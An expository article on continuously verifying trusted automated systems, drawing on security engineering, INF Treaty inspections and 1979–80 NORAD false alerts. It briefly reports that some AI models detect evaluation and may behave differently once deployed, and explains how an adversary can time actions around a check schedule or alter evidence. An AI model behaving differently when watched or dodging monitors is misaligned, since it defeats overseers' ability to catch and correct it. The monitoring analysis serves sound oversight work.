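# Continuous verification of trusted automated systems in security practice

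## What it means to trust and to verify an automated system

Continuous verification of a trusted automated system means checking the system for as long as it is in use, instead of approving it once before it goes into service. Security organisations use it for tasks where a machine's failure would do serious harm, such as warning of a missile attack, shutting down a chemical plant in an emergency or counting votes. By 2026 they also use it for AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that plan and take actions through software tools with little or no human intervention. People often sum up the practice as "trust, but verify", a slogan from 1980s arms control, but security engineers use "trust" in a narrower sense than the slogan suggests.

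### Trusted and trustworthy

In security, calling something trusted means only that something else depends on it, and isn't praise as it would be in everyday speech. *What Is Security Engineering?*, the opening chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook (2020), takes its definition from the US National Security Agency (NSA). A trusted system or component is one whose failure can break the security policy, the short statement of what a system must protect and how. A trustworthy one won't fail. In Anderson's example, an NSA employee is seen in an airport toilet selling cryptographic keys to a Chinese diplomat. He is "trusted but not trustworthy" because the agency depended on him to protect its secrets and he didn't.

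Security writers use "trusted" in different senses. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, defines a trusted process as one with privileges that let it violate the security policy "through incorrect or malicious execution", which matches the NSA sense. Yet his entry for "trusted system" describes a system that does what it should despite errors and attacks, which is close to what Ross Anderson means by trustworthy. The NSA sense is more useful here because it separates the question of whether a system is trusted from whether it should be.

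Nobody can show that a system will never fail, so in practice trustworthiness depends on evidence. *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines trust as a belief that an entity will meet certain expectations, and calls an entity trustworthy when sufficient evidence supports the claim. People often trust without such evidence, sometimes because they have no alternative and sometimes because they never noticed that they were relying on anything.

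The computer scientist Butler Lampson points out in *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* that a trusted system must be trusted *for* something, such as keeping secrets or controlling a shuttle launch. Verification therefore means gathering evidence that a system did, or is doing, the particular thing others rely on it to do.

### Before, during and after use

An organisation can gather that evidence before a system goes into service, while it runs, or from its records and results afterwards.

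Approval before use rests on tests, design reviews and sometimes mathematical proof. It can stop a faulty system before it does any harm, and the examiners can take their time. But passing some tests proves little about how the system would do on others. James Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, made this point about "tiger teams", groups of experts who try to break into a computer system to expose its flaws. If a team fails to break in, the system's security is still unknown, because the result depends so heavily on the members' skill. Anderson knew of no team that had failed. NIST says more generally that people can observe that a system is insecure, but no observation can justify declaring it secure.

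Approval also becomes outdated as parts wear out, updates change the software, and attackers find new methods. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), prepared for NIST from three workshops and 87 papers, describes further difficulties with AI systems. An AI model can respond differently to the same input, and controlled tests leave out much of what happens in real use. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently once deployed.

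Monitoring means watching a system while it runs, in time to intervene. (Rao and colleagues use the word more loosely, for any measurement after a system enters service.) It can catch faults that arose after approval, including unforeseen ones, if they show up in something the monitor observes. It misses harm that looks like ordinary work and cannot stop harm that is over before anyone can respond. One problem Rao and colleagues record is that human overseers may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of an AI system.

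An audit examines records or results afterwards to establish what happened. Auditors can work slowly and connect events that looked innocent on their own. They can prevent harm only if the result has not yet taken effect, and their findings are only as reliable as the records.

Banks have long combined these methods. Ross Anderson writes that their main threat is their own staff, and that about one percent of branch employees lose their jobs each year, mostly for petty dishonesty. Large transfers typically need two people's authorisation in advance. Alarms flag unusual volumes or patterns of transactions as they happen. Each debit against one account must match a credit to another, so staff can move money within the bank but can't create it.

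### The reference monitor

Whatever checks a trusted system is also a trusted system, because its failure can let harm through. James Anderson's report gives the best-known answer to this problem. In 1972 the Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Earlier defences were meant to keep outsiders away from the machine. The new worry was that a malicious user with a legitimate account could write programs to take over the operating system.

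James Anderson and his panel proposed to build such computers around a *reference monitor*. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor looks up whether the user behind it has permission for that kind of use. One can picture the permissions as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might use, and entries such as "read", "write" or "execute". An actual mechanism of this kind must meet three requirements:

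- It must be tamper-proof. If a user can alter the mechanism, its decisions are worthless.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs can run without passing through it, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standards.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it decides correctly in every case.

The report measured an existing product, a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system, against this list. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. However, to read or write data on a device, the program had to call the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If the supervisor itself was counted as the reference monitor, then the monitor and its supporting software ran to between 200,000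 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. The system was not tamper-proof either, since several teams had already broken into it.

A reference monitor thus replaces trust in a large system that nobody fully understands with trust in one small enough for somebody to understand. NIST still recommends the idea, in a form that covers control functions of any kind and not only access to files. Its protection is limited, because James Anderson assumed that the system had correctly identified its users, that guards and locks protected the hardware, and that the hardware worked. A reference monitor also enforces permissions without controlling how people use them, and the employee in the airport toilet may well have been authorised to read the keys he sold.

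### How often to check

A reference monitor checks every request. Many other checks take too much time or too many resources for that, so they run at intervals, and the interval determines how long a fault can go unnoticed.

Suppose a check runs every *T* hours and always finds a fault if there is one. A fault then stays hidden until the next check. If it is equally likely to begin at any moment, it stays hidden for *T*/2 hours on average. A weekly check therefore leaves a fault unnoticed for 84 hours on average and 168 at worst. If such a fault occurs once a year, the system spends about one percent of the year broken without anyone knowing.

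The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the same rule. *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), its handbook for analysts, gives *t*/2 plus the repair time as one formula for how long a failed component left a plant exposed. The repair time counts because the component stays out of service until it is repaired, even after the fault is found.

The rule assumes that every check finds the fault. If each check has only an even chance of finding it, independently of earlier checks, the average hidden time triples to 1.5*T*. The rule also assumes that the fault is accidental. An adversary who knows the timetable can start just after a check and stay hidden for nearly the whole interval, or remove the evidence before the next check. Unpredictable checks prevent the adversary from planning around the timetable, but if they come completely at random, once every *T* hours on average, the mean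 delay before the next check is *T* rather than *T*/2.

The speed of automated systems is also a strong reason to have software examine every action as it happens. With hourly checks, the average delay before a check is half an hour, and a system that takes 1,000,000 actions a day takes roughly 21,000 in that time.

### False alarms and the base rate

Software that examines every action runs into a different difficulty. Where harm is hard to define by rule, the monitor has to judge, and sometimes it judges wrongly. Take the same 1,000,000 actions a day and suppose that 10 of them are harmful. The monitor catches 99% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of harmless ones. That sounds excellent. Each day it produces:

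- 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 real alarms
- 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

The staff receive about 1,010 alarms a day, of which about 10, or just under 1%, are real. At five minutes each, the alarms take 84 hours to investigate, enough to fill the shifts of ten people. A better detection rate barely helps, since a monitor that caught all 10 harmful actions would still raise the same thousand false alarms.

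People tend to judge what an alarm means without considering how common the harmful event is to begin with (its base rate), a mistake statisticians call the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this to software that detects computer break-ins. Its example is a small installation that logs 1,000,000 records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in 10 records. Even a detector that misses nothing needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real, and Axelsson expects that people would no longer care when the alarm goes off.

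His intrusion figures were assumptions, as he acknowledged, but his conclusion that detectors are limited by their ability to suppress false alarms does not depend on the exact values. Of the detectors whose published test results he reviewed, several had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, though some that look for known attack patterns came close to the standard.

It is less certain how many false alarms people will tolerate. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security and borrowed from research on power stations, paper mills and large ships, where it seemed most operators would lose faith in a device long before half its alarms were false. An attacker can exploit this loss of trust. Axelsson notes that security specialists have long known that the best time to attack an ordinary electronic alarm system is during a building's normal operation, when the staff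 who watch it are more used to false alarms and so more likely to be lax.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma staff face. Acting on every alarm is costly, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. The paper proposes waiting before acting on a signal. Another option is to monitor fewer actions. If all 10 harmful actions fall within a risky class of 10,000, such as large payments, the same monitor raises only about 20 alarms a day, and half of them are real. However, the monitor would miss any harmful actions outside that class.

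### Independent evidence

Another remedy is to check each alarm a second time. Suppose a second monitor has the same error rates as the first, makes its errors independently, and re-examines the 1,010 alarms. It confirms nearly all of the 10 real alarms and only about one of the 1,000 false ones, leaving staff with about 11 to review. But if both monitors misread the same harmless actions, perhaps because one company trained them on the same data, the second check removes almost none of the false alarms.

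If two checks each miss one fault in 100 and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same fault one time in 10,000. If a tenth of each check's misses instead come from a cause that defeats both at once, such as a shared sensor or power supply, together they miss about one fault in 925, and a third check with the same weakness barely improves on that. If every miss has a shared cause, two checks catch no more faults than one. Reliability engineers call these shared failures common-cause or common-mode failures, and the NRC handbook devotes a section to them. NIST recommends diversity as the remedy, meaning components that differ enough that one event won't disable them all in the same way.

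The system under examination must also be unable to alter the evidence. A program's log of its own activity is weak evidence, because a fault or an intruder may have altered it. Ross Anderson explains that bank alarms use cryptography on the line to the security company so that a robber cannot forge the "all's well" signal. Banks also make staff take regular holidays without computer access, so that a fraud needing daily attention may come to light. Evidence is fully independent when the system cannot alter it and it does not fail for the same reason as the system. Complete independence is rare, since even separate teams may work from the same mistaken specification.

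### Five questions about any check

Five questions describe any arrangement of this kind, and they apply equally to a weapons inspection, an early-warning network, a vote-counting machine and an AI agent:

1. What do the checkers examine?
2. Who are they, and do they answer to the people who run the system?
3. How often do they check?
4. What evidence do they use, and how independent is it?
5. What happens when a check fails?

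Rao and colleagues list as open questions who should monitor AI systems, and what, when, why and how they should monitor. One participant in their workshops found it unclear what the plan was "for when an anomaly is detected". Some systems cannot safely stop, and NIST allows either a halt in a secure state or, where stopping would do more harm, continued operation in a reduced mode.

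## The INF Treaty and the origin of "trust, but verify"

US President Ronald Reagan made "trust, but verify" famous in English while negotiating with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev over nuclear missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which they signed on 8 December 1987, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors from each country then checked the other's compliance for 13 years. Although they were checking a government's promise rather than a machine, they still had to decide how often to look and how to get evidence the other side could not alter, and they faced an opponent with good reason to search for gaps.

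### A Soviet slogan

The Russian phrase, *doveryai, no proveryai*, rhymes. English-language writers often attribute it to Lenin, but his works don't contain it. He did tell his followers to "put no faith in words" and to check what people had done. The phrase doesn't seem to be an old proverb either, since Vladimir Dal's huge nineteenth-century collection of Russian proverbs has nothing like it.

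Konstantin Dushenko, a Russian scholar of proverbs, dates the set phrase to 1938, late in Stalin's Great Purge. That January, the Communist Party's Central Committee condemned local party organisations for persecuting members indiscriminately. On 7 February the party newspaper *Pravda* published a leading article, "The Bolshevik Style of Work – Trust and Verify", which advised officials to be somewhat less suspicious. It said that only an enemy gained from "blind distrust" and that officials should trust people while supervising them. Two weeks later a Moscow party newspaper printed the version with "but".

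Reagan learned the proverb "trust, but verify" from Suzanne Massie, a writer on Russian culture who met him many times between 1984 and 1987. She told him that Russians like to talk in proverbs and taught him this one. When he recited it at the INF Treaty signing ceremony, Gorbachev said, "You repeat that at every meeting," and Reagan answered, "I like it."

American officials have since reworked the phrase. In 2013, after agreeing with Russia on how to dispose of Syria's chemical weapons, Secretary of State John Kerry said the old adage needed an update and proposed "verify and verify". In 2020, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo recommended "distrust and verify" for dealing with China. Designers of computer networks now say "never trust, always verify".

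### Counting the missiles

Verification of the treaty began with an attached memorandum in which each government listed its missiles and launchers, their dimensions and weights, and where it kept them. The US State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) counts 31 declared American sites and 133 Soviet ones. Such a list is only the other side's claim, but it is specific enough for inspectors to disprove. If they find one more missile at a base than the list declares, the host has to explain it.

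According to *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, Harahan's official history of the US inspection agency, American teams made 114 inspections and Soviet teams 31 in the first 60 days, starting on 1 July 1988. Together they recorded 7,681 missiles, launchers and other listed items. One team from each country also measured and weighed the other's weapons, and the Americans picked their samples of each type at random. These measurements, rather than the figures each country had supplied, became the standard for later inspections. The Soviets at first said that their SS-20 missile was too unstable to leave its canister. In *The INF Treaty*, a talk he gave as the agency's director, Lajoie recalls that they eventually gave way, and that his inspectors weighed and measured both of the missile's stages with American instruments.

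Lajoie lists five kinds of inspection:

- *Baseline inspections* checked the declared lists in the first two months.
- *Elimination inspections* let inspectors watch the destruction of the missiles.
- *Close-out inspections* confirmed that a base had given up its missiles and the equipment that supported them.
- *Short-notice inspections* returned to listed sites, including closed ones, to see whether missiles had come back.
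- *Portal monitoring* kept inspectors permanently at the gates of one factory in each country.

Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 altogether. If the Americans had chosen among the 133 Soviet sites at random, they would have visited a given site about once every seven years, even at the highest quota. The inspections relied on surprise rather than frequency. Because the host could not predict the next visit, it had to keep every listed site free of banned items. Under the treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists has published, the team named its site only after reaching an agreed airport in the host country. The host then had nine hours to get the team to the site. During an inspection, no vehicle big enough to carry a banned item could leave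 until the inspectors had examined it.

The methods of destruction were crude and easy to watch. The US Army bolted its Pershing rocket motors to a stand, burned off the fuel and crushed the casings. The Air Force sawed its cruise missiles in half. Each side could also destroy up to 100 missiles by launching them. By the end of May 1991, the United States had eliminated 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, including 654 SS-20s. Over the full 13 years of inspections, the State Department reports, the United States carried out 851 and the Soviet Union and its successor states 540.

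### Watching the factory gates

Destroying the existing missiles would have achieved little if a factory could secretly build new ones. The Americans worried most about a plant at Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals. The plant had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed.

Harahan writes that the SS-20 and SS-25 had physically similar first stages and canisters close in size and weight, and that they left the plant in similar railcars. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. Their second stages were 2.87 and 3.07 metres long respectively, so an inspector might have to detect a 20-centimetre difference inside a closed canister in a closed railcar.

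The treaty therefore let up to 30 Americans live beside the factory and watch its gates day and night. In return, up to 30 Soviet inspectors watched a plant at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. Neither group could go inside the plant it was watching. The Americans at Votkinsk patrolled a 4.7-kilometre perimeter in pairs. A contractor, Hughes Technical Services, supplied up to 23 of the 30 Americans, and military officers and civilians from the inspection agency filled the other posts.

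The Federation of American Scientists copy of the protocol sets out what happened at the gate:

1. Large shipments had to leave through one gate. The plant could have no more than two other exits, and sensors watched those.
2. Before a shipment big and heavy enough to hold a banned missile reached the gate, the host declared whether it contained a missile, or a missile stage, of that size.
3. The inspectors could weigh and measure any vehicle. If it was too small or too light, it went on its way.
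4. If a vehicle was large enough but the host said that it held no such missile, the host had to prove it.
5. If the host said that it did hold one, the inspectors could measure the canister, take an image of its contents, and, eight times a year, have a canister opened.

Much of the routine monitoring was automatic. Lajoie describes television cameras and sensors in the ground that set off an alarm in the inspectors' office whenever a vehicle left. An infrared device measured the outline of whatever came out and compared it with the dimensions of an SS-20. The treaty also permitted scales, but the Americans chose not to install any at Votkinsk. Scales can rule out a vehicle that is too light, but they would have been poor at distinguishing two missiles whose canisters weighed nearly the same.

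The Soviets had the simpler task at Magna, because the United States made no permitted missile that resembled a banned one. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left the plant each week. Soviet inspectors used a tape and a fixed measuring rod to check whether any cargo exceeded 3.68 metres in length and 1.02 metres in diameter, the size of the Pershing II's first stage. They could have installed an imaging machine but chose not to.

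Opening the canister was the most direct check on an SS-25, but inspectors looking in from the front had trouble seeing past the third stage. When Lajoie gave his talk, his government was negotiating for an instrument that could reach in and measure the second stage.

How much protection do eight openings a year give? Maynard Glitman, the chief US negotiator, recalled in an oral history published by ADST that experts on sampling thought the number a very good one (he remembered it as three or four). The answer depends on how much the other side cheats. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a factory ships 80 missiles a year and the inspectors open 8 at random:

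- If 1 of the 80 is banned, they have a 10% chance of finding it.
- If 10 are banned, they have a 67% chance of finding at least one.
- If 20 are banned, the chance is 91%.

Sampling at this rate would probably expose a factory that had resumed making SS-20s in quantity but miss a single smuggled missile. One missile would have made little military difference, and a government planning to cheat would have had to risk detection again every year.

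### The X-ray machine

The Americans wanted an X-ray machine to examine every missile. Glitman says he suggested one half-jokingly during the negotiations. A scientist told him that anything powerful enough to see through a canister would "cook everything between Votkinsk and the Urals". The negotiators wrote the machine into the treaty anyway, before anyone had built it.

The X-ray system, CargoScan, stood in its own building on a railway spur outside the gate. A cable pulled the railcar between an X-ray source and a detector, and the image let inspectors measure the length and diameter of the missile's second stage without opening anything. Lajoie wanted to rule out the possibility that the factory would hide an SS-20 in a sleeve made to look like an SS-25, though he didn't think the Soviets were likely to try this at the one plant where 30 Americans lived at the gate.

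The last of the X-ray equipment was installed at Votkinsk in January 1990, a year and a half after the inspectors arrived. The Americans declared it ready the following month, but the Soviets disagreed. According to Harahan, Soviet officials raised concerns about the storage of magnetic tapes, the procedures for operating the machine jointly, and X-ray safety. Lifflander (2015), an American inspector who was there, writes in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* that the Soviets also feared what the X-rays might do to the missile's solid fuel and reveal about its design. The fear about the design was reasonable, because the SS-25 was one of the most modern Soviet missiles and the Americans were entitled only to establish that it wasn't an SS-20.

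On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the factory. The inspectors measured it and asked to scan it, but the Soviets refused the scan. Both sides agreed to park the railcar in a building on the American compound, where they watched it together for eight days while their governments talked. Lifflander remembers the Soviet guards putting their rifles on the floor and tossing a foam football with the Americans. The factory told the Americans that its fines from the Defence Ministry for late delivery had reached $27,000.

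On 9 March the Soviets announced that they were taking the missile away. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, declared that they had denied his government a treaty right, and he asked them to open the canister instead. They opened it, and inspectors shone flashlights along the missile and saw three stages, consistent with an SS-25. The railcar left, and two more missiles left the same day after inspectors measured their railcars by hand, again without a scan.

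Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both capitals then spent five days at the plant. They agreed on technical and operating changes that met the Soviet concerns and still let the machine do what the treaty allowed. By the end of March the inspectors were scanning railcars.

Lifflander says that the Americans classed the blocked check as an "ambiguity" rather than a violation. Instead, they used a weaker check that the treaty already provided, recorded their objection, and referred the dispute to people with authority to settle it. Lajoie says that his agency recorded what it found and sent the data to Washington, where others decided whether the Soviet Union was complying.

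### Sharing an instrument with the other side

CargoScan posed a problem that arises whenever one side brings an instrument onto the other's territory. The host has to know that the instrument reveals no secrets beyond what the agreement allows, and the inspector has to know that the host hasn't altered it. Satisfying one side can alarm the other, because a host who takes the instrument apart to look for hidden sensors could also tamper with it. If the inspector keeps the host away from it, the host can't check what it contains.

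The INF protocol dealt with this mainly through joint custody. Soviet escorts examined American equipment at the airport in front of the inspectors until both sides were satisfied that it could only perform functions connected with the inspection. Equipment stored there was kept in tamper-proof containers in a secure facility, under a "dual key" system that prevented either side from reaching it alone. When nobody is watching, a seal should leave a sign that someone has been in, though it may not keep them out.

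During most inspections, the host's escort took photographs at the inspectors' request, using the inspectors' camera, which produced two instant prints, one for each side. The host thus controlled where the camera pointed, and the inspectors knew that the camera was sound. Neither side could doctor its print without the risk that the other would show its own copy.

Equipment at the factory gates was harder to protect because it stayed in the host country for years. The protocol forbade the host to interfere with it, but a government prepared to cheat could ignore that rule. The protocol also let inspectors use "data authentication devices", meant to reveal whether someone had changed a reading between the instrument and the person relying on it.

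Sampling gave some protection even if all of this failed. If someone had altered CargoScan to always show an SS-25, an inspector looking into the open end of a canister would still have seen the actual missile. Finding an SS-20 there would have exposed both the missile and the tampering. The two sides can also sample the instruments. If an inspector brings ten identical devices, the host can choose one at random to take apart and another for the inspector to use. The host learns what is in the devices, and the inspector uses one that the host hasn't opened.

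Inspectors were always on duty at Votkinsk. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, has automated part of such work with cameras and uranium-enrichment monitors that run unattended inside nuclear plants. These instruments depend more heavily on seals and authenticated data because the host may be alone with them for long periods.

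### Does someone who trusts need to verify?

An obvious objection to Reagan's slogan is that someone who insists on checking evidently doesn't trust the other person, since trust would make checking unnecessary. On this view, "trust, but verify" is a polite way of saying "I don't trust you". Kerry made a similar point in 2015 when he said that nothing in the nuclear agreement with Iran depended on trust.

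Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016), in *Trust or verification?*, set out this view and argue against it. They define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable in the expectation that the other side will not take advantage. Accepting inspectors fits that definition, since by admitting Americans to secret missile plants, Gorbachev exposed his country to spying and himself to political attack at home. In 1986, the General Staff, the Defence Ministry and the KGB had already opposed on-site inspection when Gorbachev accepted it for military exercises in Europe. As the Politburo argued over that decision, Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, repeatedly accused the Soviet negotiator who favoured it of "state treason". Wheeler and colleagues argue that Gorbachev took such risks because his meetings with Reagan had persuaded him that Reagan would not exploit them. In their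 account, verification required some trust to begin with and could then build more.

One rival explanation is that the failing Soviet economy left Gorbachev no choice. Wheeler and colleagues accept that economic weakness helped, but argue that the other leading candidates for his job in 1985 would probably have continued the confrontation. A second explanation is that Soviet concessions carried no real risk because the country had so many nuclear weapons left. Wheeler and colleagues reply that vulnerability depends on what the people involved believe, and much of the Soviet military believed the risk was serious.

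Much of Wheeler and colleagues' evidence comes from memoirs and later interviews, which weakens their case. They give an example of how recollections can become more favourable over time. Gorbachev's 1996 memoir calls an April 1987 meeting with Secretary of State George Shultz a "milestone", but his report to the Politburo at the time complained that Shultz had brought nothing new. Their argument is also mostly about the trust that the inspected side needs, whereas the slogan is about the inspector. Reagan could have demanded the same inspections while believing the worst of Gorbachev. Wheeler and colleagues concede that, whatever the two leaders felt, neither could have won over the sceptics in his own government without strict verification.

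The objection is much weaker if "trust" means dependence, as it does in security engineering. The United States depended on the Soviet promise regardless of what Americans thought of Soviet character, so it had good reason to check. People who depend on a machine have the same reason to check it, although its owner, like Gorbachev, may have to be persuaded to allow inspections.

### What the inspectors could not check

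Lajoie warned that the treaty did not provide "anyplace, anytime" inspection. His teams could visit only declared sites and look only for the weapon types the treaty covered. If the Soviet Union had built missiles at a secret factory, the Americans would have had to find it with satellites or spies. The inspectors also did not watch the destruction of the nuclear weapons themselves. The US Army, for example, removed the warheads and guidance systems from its Pershings before it burned the motors.

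The negotiators knew they were leaving gaps. In the ADST interview, Glitman describes a "nightmare, dream" cycle in which his team would imagine a way to cheat, devise a rule against it, and wake up the next day with another. Every new rule also applied to the United States. An official on the National Security Council noticed that the American draft would let Soviet inspectors demand entry to a Kellogg's factory that made Froot Loops cereal. After that, Glitman says, the Americans began to calm down and accept that verification could be good enough without being complete.

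One limit they accepted was on how long inspections could continue. The ban on the missiles was permanent, but the right to inspect ended on 31 May 2001. Glitman explains that experts expected any remaining missiles to be obsolete after about 13 years. That reasoning held for the old missiles but didn't account for new ones a country might design.

The United States became suspicious of a new Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, in 2013. From 2014 the State Department's annual compliance reports found Russia in violation of the treaty, which Russia denied, according to Russia Matters. In December 2018 Russia refused to let the United States inspect the missile, The Moscow Times reported in *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile at Heart of Nuclear Dispute* (2018). Russia maintained that the missile's range was too short for the treaty to apply. The United States gave six months' notice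 of its withdrawal on 2 February 2019, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

Darya Dolzikova thinks continued inspections might have helped save the treaty. In *The Role of Verification in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Dispute*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, she argues that an on-site inspection within the first year could have settled the matter before it became a public quarrel. With inspections over, the two countries had only satellites and a joint commission that had no agreed procedure for ordering a visit. She also admits that no amount of inspection helps when a government does not intend to comply.

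The original inspections probably would not have caught this missile anyway. The short-notice teams could visit only sites declared in the 1980s, and the factory-gate rules covered only shipments big enough to hold an intermediate-range *ballistic* missile, so a shipment containing a smaller cruise missile could have passed the inspectors without breaking those rules. For future treaties, Dolzikova proposes a right to demand an inspection in response to a particular suspicion for as long as the treaty lasts. That right would have come closer to what was needed.

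Inspections continued for a time under other treaties. Lifflander (2012), in *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, notes that START, a separate treaty on long-range missiles, extended the American presence at Votkinsk. A later agreement, New START, also provided for inspections in both countries, but Russia suspended them during Joe Biden's presidency. Ritter, one of the first American inspectors at Votkinsk, writes in the opinion piece *Sometimes Humanity Gets it Right* that Moscow justified the suspension by complaining that the United States was keeping Russian inspectors out of American sites while demanding access to Russian ones. New START was due to expire in 2026.

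## False attack warnings from NORAD's computers, 1979–1980

On 9 November 1979, and on 3 and 6 June 1980, computers at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters in Colorado, reported Soviet missile attacks that were not happening. All three alarms arose from tests or checks of the warning system. Officers recognised each as false within minutes because they could consult the sensors without relying on the computers.

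### Sensors, computers and conferences

US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the June alarms. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes how the system worked. Satellites detected the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars then tracked the missile. The radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) scanned for intercontinental missiles, while the Pave Paws radars scanned for missiles launched from submarines off the American coasts.

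Inside Cheyenne Mountain, 84 computers running more than 10 million software instructions processed the data, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO). That was over thirty times as much code as James Anderson's panel had thought too large to analyse completely. NORAD sent the results to three other command posts: the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and its backup in Maryland. These three posts also received data directly from the satellites and Pave Paws, but the other sensors, including BMEWS, sent data only to NORAD.

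When a signal needed judgement, officers at the four posts held a conference by telephone. There were three grades of conference, and Hart and Goldwater counted how often officers used each:

| Conference | Who joined | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 78 | 69 |
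| Threat assessment | Senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | 0 | 0 |

Officers therefore considered a possible threat about twice a week. The satellites had to be sensitive enough to detect every launch, so they also picked up other heat sources. Because real attacks were so rare, almost every alarm was bound to be false, and the grades let officers dismiss most of them with little effort.

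GAO lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June. However, the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, records that officers kept the alarm from reaching that level, so the senators' count of four is probably right.

Two of the four conferences followed detections of real objects, not computer faults. In October 1979, a falling rocket body registered on radar as a submarine-launched missile. In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four missiles from a submarine for training. The area one of them might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980).

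### Test data on the live displays

In November 1979, NORAD was testing software on the computers it also used for attack warnings. Data simulating a mass Soviet attack reached the live displays at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon simultaneously. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) calls this a distortion, because the simulation was part of a software test and nobody could explain how it had reached the live displays. After a four-month investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

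Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. Meanwhile, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, officers reviewed the raw satellite data and checked with the radar sites. Neither showed an attack. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* says the scare lasted six minutes.

Three command posts had seen the same attack on their displays, but this did not confirm the attack because all three displays depended on the same computers. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, it got a separate test facility that cost $16 million.

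### A line check that looked like an attack

NORAD also tested its links to the other command posts by continuously sending messages over them. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In 1980, a 46-cent chip in the small NORAD computer that assembled the messages apparently began replacing some of the zeros with twos. The messages then showed 2, 200 or 2,020 missiles instead of none.

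The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Jimmy Carter, reports a six-second burst of false numbers on 28 May, too brief for anyone to act on. The memo and the senators' report together give this sequence for 3 June:

- At 2:26 a.m. SAC's display showed 2 missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The count soon reached 200.
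- SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Within two minutes of the first warning, SAC still ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.
- Six minutes after the first warning, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles, supposedly detected by BMEWS.
- After twelve minutes the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, and the duty officer there called a missile display conference. The display then showed 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had supposedly landed already.
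- The duty officer raised the conference to a threat assessment. It ended 32 minutes after the first warning, and SAC's alert ended a minute later.

The officers had concluded early that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed no attack, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and the command posts were seeing different attacks. But they could not find the source. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and did not show the false data, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending to everyone else.

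The duty officer called the threat assessment conference partly to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also set off precautions. The Pacific Command prepared its airborne command post for take-off, and the aircraft left even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no attack. It stayed in the air for several hours.

To find the fault, NORAD ran the system again in the same configuration, still connected to the other command posts. The fault returned on the afternoon of 6 June. A program NORAD had installed to catch a repeat did not detect the error immediately, and SAC's crews started their engines again. This time NORAD at once declared that it had no confidence in the warning, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software.

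The chip probably caused both June alarms. Engineers at Ford Aerospace, which had supplied the communications computers, concluded that it did, but in July Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the chip fail again in tests.

### How a checksum would have caught the fault

GAO attributed the June alarms to insufficient software checks on outgoing messages. One standard check is an error-detecting code. The sender calculates a short number, or checksum, from the message and transmits both. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the two checksums differ.

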